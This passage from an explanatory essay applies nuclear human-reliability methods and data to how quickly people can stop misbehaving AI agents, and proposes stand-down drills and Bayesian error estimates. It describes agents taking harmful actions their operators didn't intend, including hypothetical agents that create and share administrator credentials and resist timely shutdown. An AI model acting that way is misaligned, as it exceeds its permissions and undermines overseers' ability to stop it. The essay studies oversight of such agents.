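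More data would help, and nuclear organisations have been collecting it during routine training. According to NRC's *Want to Improve Simulator Training?*, the South Texas Project plant has used a system called SACADA since 2013 and shares its crews' results with the regulator. Plant staff divide each simulated accident into small tasks and record whether the crew did each one satisfactorily. One such accident, a burst tube with a stuck valve, has 14 tasks, including "identify the ruptured steam generator" and "initiate the cooldown". NRC has released the results up to March 2019, grouped into detecting alarms, reading instruments, diagnosing, deciding and acting.

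South Korean researchers built a similar system, HuREX, in which specialists review videos and logs of the training sessions. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the HuREX table for one reactor design had 45,000 rows, each for a single small step such as checking a reading.

Even these large databases have few records for any one situation. One set of SACADA data contained 25,784 crew performances of 2,014 tasks, or about 13 per task. If a crew never fails in 13 attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. Analysts therefore pool tasks done under similar conditions. But SACADA has between 60,000 and 3 million possible combinations of conditions, depending on the type of task, so someone has to decide which ones are similar enough, sometimes by expert judgement.

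IDHEAS-DATA has a wider range of sources. NRC staff compiled an earlier version from a literature review that included data from simulators and real operations. NRC published a report on the database in January 2025, followed in July by a handbook of human errors and a verification of the data. IDHEAS-DATA is probably the best source of a starting value for a task that has no close match in a control room.

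Kim and colleagues require the procedures and screens to be the same as in the simulator when HuREX is used, which is seldom the case in AI incidents. Otherwise, the analyst has to work out how much the differences matter. The differences matter less for reading a list of credentials than for working out why an agent created those credentials.

### Whether "human error" is the right thing to count

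Some safety researchers think better data wouldn't solve the main problem. Erik Hollnagel, who developed CREAM, has argued since the 1980s that "human error" isn't a distinct kind of action. People constantly adapt their work to the circumstances, for example by skipping a check that hardly ever finds anything. This usually saves time and nobody remarks on it, but when the same habit ends badly, people call it an error. Sidney Dekker makes a related argument that people's actions generally made sense to them given what they knew and wanted at the time, so an investigator who stops at "the operator made a mistake" has missed what needs fixing.

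The leaking valve at Halden supports them. All seven crews missed the leak within the five-minute limit, almost certainly because of the task. The procedure sent the crews on to the next steps, and clear signs of the leak appeared only after the limit had passed, so retraining one of the crews would have been pointless.

The usual reply is that somebody still has to make design decisions. The company with the 200 agents can rewrite its diagnostic guide, set up a second team or make the server hold suspicious updates automatically. To choose sensibly, it needs to estimate how often each option would leave the agents in control. Without an estimate, it would be choosing by a guess that nobody has written down or checked. The estimate also needn't blame anyone. "The agents can still alter the update at 15:40" describes a failure of the whole arrangement, including the screens, the procedure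 and the time allowed.

This reply seems right, but in practice calculation can replace thought. An analyst who multiplies eight factors may never ask why a sensible person would dismiss the alert. At Halden, the analysts who worked out how a crew might fail predicted what happened in more detail, and often accurately. Their probabilities weren't consistently closer to the results, though, because they had no reliable way to turn a good description into a number. It therefore makes sense to describe the likely failures first, then estimate their probability, and to trust the description more.

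### What applies to AI incidents

The studies' findings about analysts probably apply to AI incidents. Analysts underestimated difficult diagnoses, expected people to be faster than they were, and drew different conclusions from similar interviews. They knew far more about reactors than anyone knows about cooperating agents, so there is no reason to expect them to do better with AI incidents. They were better at ranking tasks by difficulty, which suggests that comparisons between tasks are more reliable than individual probabilities.

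The figures for operators are harder to transfer. A simulated reactor, unlike a group of agents, reacts to a given action in much the same way each time, so all 14 crews at Halden could face the same accident. The crews were also licensed and practised the burst-tube procedure twice a year.

Control room procedures are also much better tested than any AI playbook. The procedures at Halden still didn't cover the harder accidents in enough detail, so crews had to rely on their own judgement. The four American crews had practised losing the pumps' cooling water only as part of a general power failure, and all of them failed when it happened another way. Few AI responders will have practised anything as close to the incident they face.

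All these differences probably make errors more likely in AI incidents, but nobody knows by how much. A more detailed model of the changing situation might help, although it would need data too. Liinasuo, Karanta and Kling (2021), in *Dynamic human reliability analysis*, asked six Finnish and Swedish risk analysts about such models. The analysts mostly expected more realistic results, particularly for long accidents. But one warned that with so little data, a more detailed model might not be more realistic, and another said that statistics can seldom validate the probabilities. If validation is that difficult for nuclear plants, which have decades of data, it is certainly no easier for AI agents today.

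### Why public incidents can't supply a rate

Real AI incidents may not be a better source than reactors, because companies often don't fully disclose what caused them. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. By 30 October 2026 it listed 59 cases from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of them (about 14 cases) and the exact model and version in 12 per cent.

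The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. This includes the time the company took to notice the incident, investigate it and decide what to publish, so it isn't a response time. The true median is probably longer, because the list is missing recent incidents that were disclosed slowly. An incident that began in September 2026, for example, could be on the list only if the company disclosed it within about two months.

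The ledger also leaves out the times responders succeeded, as the OpenAI and Anthropic cases do. Suppose, for illustration, that people responded too late in 40 of the 59 cases. Late responses would make up 34 per cent of all incidents if companies had quietly handled another 60 in time, but only 0.7 per cent if they had quietly handled another 6,000. The ledger doesn't show which figure is closer to the true rate.

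The reports also leave out near misses. An executive quoted by IT Brew suggests the system for publishing software vulnerabilities as a model for AI disclosures. That would make the reports more complete and easier to compare, but they still wouldn't count the agents that someone stopped in time. US aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses. It has been valuable for finding hazards, but it doesn't yield error rates either, because pilots and controllers choose what to report.

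Collections of ordinary software failures are much larger. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) contained nearly 10,000 public reports by 2022. Its researchers advise companies not to judge themselves by mean time to repair, because most incidents are short and a few are extremely long. If nine incidents take 20 minutes each and a tenth takes 12 hours, the mean is 90 minutes, which is not close to the length of any of them.

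The mean also changes a great deal by chance. Suppose a company has 12 incidents a quarter, and their lengths vary as much as the response times for the invoice agent did (a sigma of 0.8). Its mean repair time will fall by at least 10 per cent from one quarter to the next about 39 per cent of the time, even if nothing has improved. A manager could wrongly credit a new monitoring tool for such a fall. The mean is also a poor basis for estimating error probabilities because it doesn't show how often people finished before the harm was done. The company should keep the individual times and compare each one with its deadline.

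### A stop drill

A company that stages its own incidents can count successes as well as failures, but only if the exercise requires people to act. In 2024, CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, in which specialists from government and industry talked through an invented case. The exercises helped CISA write a playbook for sharing information, and they probably showed which participants didn't know whom to call. CISA didn't publish response times or error counts from them. A discussion couldn't have produced realistic ones, because participants who only describe revoking credentials don't spend the time it takes to do it and can't revoke the wrong ones by mistake.

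Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a more demanding test called a stand-down drill. An organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer access any system. It should do this with agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. This is a good test of the technology, but to test the responders too, the organisation has to let them discover the problem themselves.

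The company with the 200 agents could run such a drill in a sealed copy of its systems. An organiser outside the on-call team picks a time at random and starts test agents that open an administrator account and share credentials, and the usual monitor raises an alert. The organiser decides beforehand what counts as success, such as "within 40 minutes of the alert, no agent is running and no credential works", because people would otherwise be tempted to pass a team that was nearly in time. Some drills should begin with a harmless alert, because a team that stops everything as soon as it gets an alert would pass all the other drills.

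| What to record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| When the alert appears, when someone opens it, when someone orders the stop, and when the last credential fails | The median and spread of response times |
| What the responder believes is happening, in her own words, at several points | Wrong diagnoses, as distinct from slow ones |
| Each missed or incorrect step, and who corrected it | Execution errors and the chance of recovery |
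| The versions of the model, monitor and procedure | Whether results from different months are comparable |
| The time of day, how long she has been awake, and whether she suspected a drill | The effects of fatigue and surprise |

The company should record the responder's beliefs as she expresses them on the call, because hindsight will affect her answer if the organiser asks her afterwards. The company also has to count every drill it starts, including any it abandons because they were going badly.

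### What a dozen drills can show

Suppose the team fails 3 drills out of 12. The simplest estimate of the error probability is 3/12, or 0.25. Both simulator studies used a Bayesian method that is better suited to small numbers, starting from what statisticians call a Jeffreys prior. In effect, it adds half a failure and half a success to the count:

estimated error probability = (3 + 0.5) ÷ (12 + 1) = 0.27

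The method also gives a range, with a 95 per cent chance that the true value lies between 0.08 and 0.53. That range is too wide to distinguish the calculated 0.39 from the 0.16 that the company might achieve with a better diagnostic guide. But the drills are strong evidence against the 0.81 that resulted from using HEART for diagnosis. If 0.81 were right, a team would fail 3 or fewer of 12 drills only about 4 times in 100,000.

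The company can combine the drills with its earlier estimate. Kim and colleagues describe a formula for doing this with SACADA data, in which the analyst decides how many observations the earlier estimate is worth. If she treats the 0.39 as equal to four drills, the result is:

(0.39 × 4 + 3) ÷ (4 + 12) = 0.29

If she gives it the same weight as 100 drills, the answer is 0.38, and the team's actual performance hardly affects that figure. Given the results from Halden, a lower weight seems wiser.

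A perfect record is easy to overrate. If a team passes 20 drills out of 20, its true failure rate could still be about 14 per cent, because a team with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20 by luck:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

With the Jeffreys prior, the bound is about 9 per cent, so the choice of method matters when there are no failures. The company would need 299 drills without a failure to show by the stricter calculation that the rate is below 1 per cent. At one drill a month, that would take about 25 years, and the agents would have changed many times by then.

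Short drills can help with part of this. Ten engineers could each practise revoking a credential 30 times in a few weeks, which would give 300 trials of that step. Repeating the same drill doesn't work for diagnosis, because an engineer who has seen the fault once knows the answer. But rough figures are enough for diagnosis. If people get it wrong a third of the time, a dozen varied drills will probably reveal the problem.

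All these calculations assume that the drills are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. If four engineers do three drills each, and one of them is new and fails all three, the company has learned more about her training than about the team, and the range of 0.08 to 0.53 is too narrow. People also improve with practice, so early failures may overstate the present error rate.

### Whether drills reproduce stress

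An announced drill removes the surprise, which made a large difference to the airline pilots in Casner's simulator. It also removes most of the fear, because nobody will lose money or a job if the test agents win. The crews who supplied the data for the nuclear databases also knew they were in a simulator. An error rate from announced drills is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for diagnosis.

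Unannounced drills bring back some of the surprise, but a responder who thinks the incident is real may phone a customer's bank or shut down a live service. If drills are frequent, she may also mistake a real alert for a drill and respond slowly. The company can reduce both risks by telling staff that a drill will happen sometime that month, having the organiser listen to the call, and requiring people to treat every alert as real until the organiser says otherwise.

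Measuring the effect of surprise would take many drills. If a team failed 2 of 20 announced drills and 6 of 20 unannounced ones, surprise might have tripled the failure rate. But a difference at least that large would occur about 24 per cent of the time even if surprise had no effect.

Real alerts are an easier way to check estimates of the first few minutes. A false alarm at 02:10 comes without warning, so it shows how quickly someone wakes up, logs in and finds the right screen. The company probably has these times already. If engineers take a median of four minutes to open a drill alert and eleven to open a real one at night, the company should add the seven-minute difference to its drill times before it calculates the chance of responding too late.
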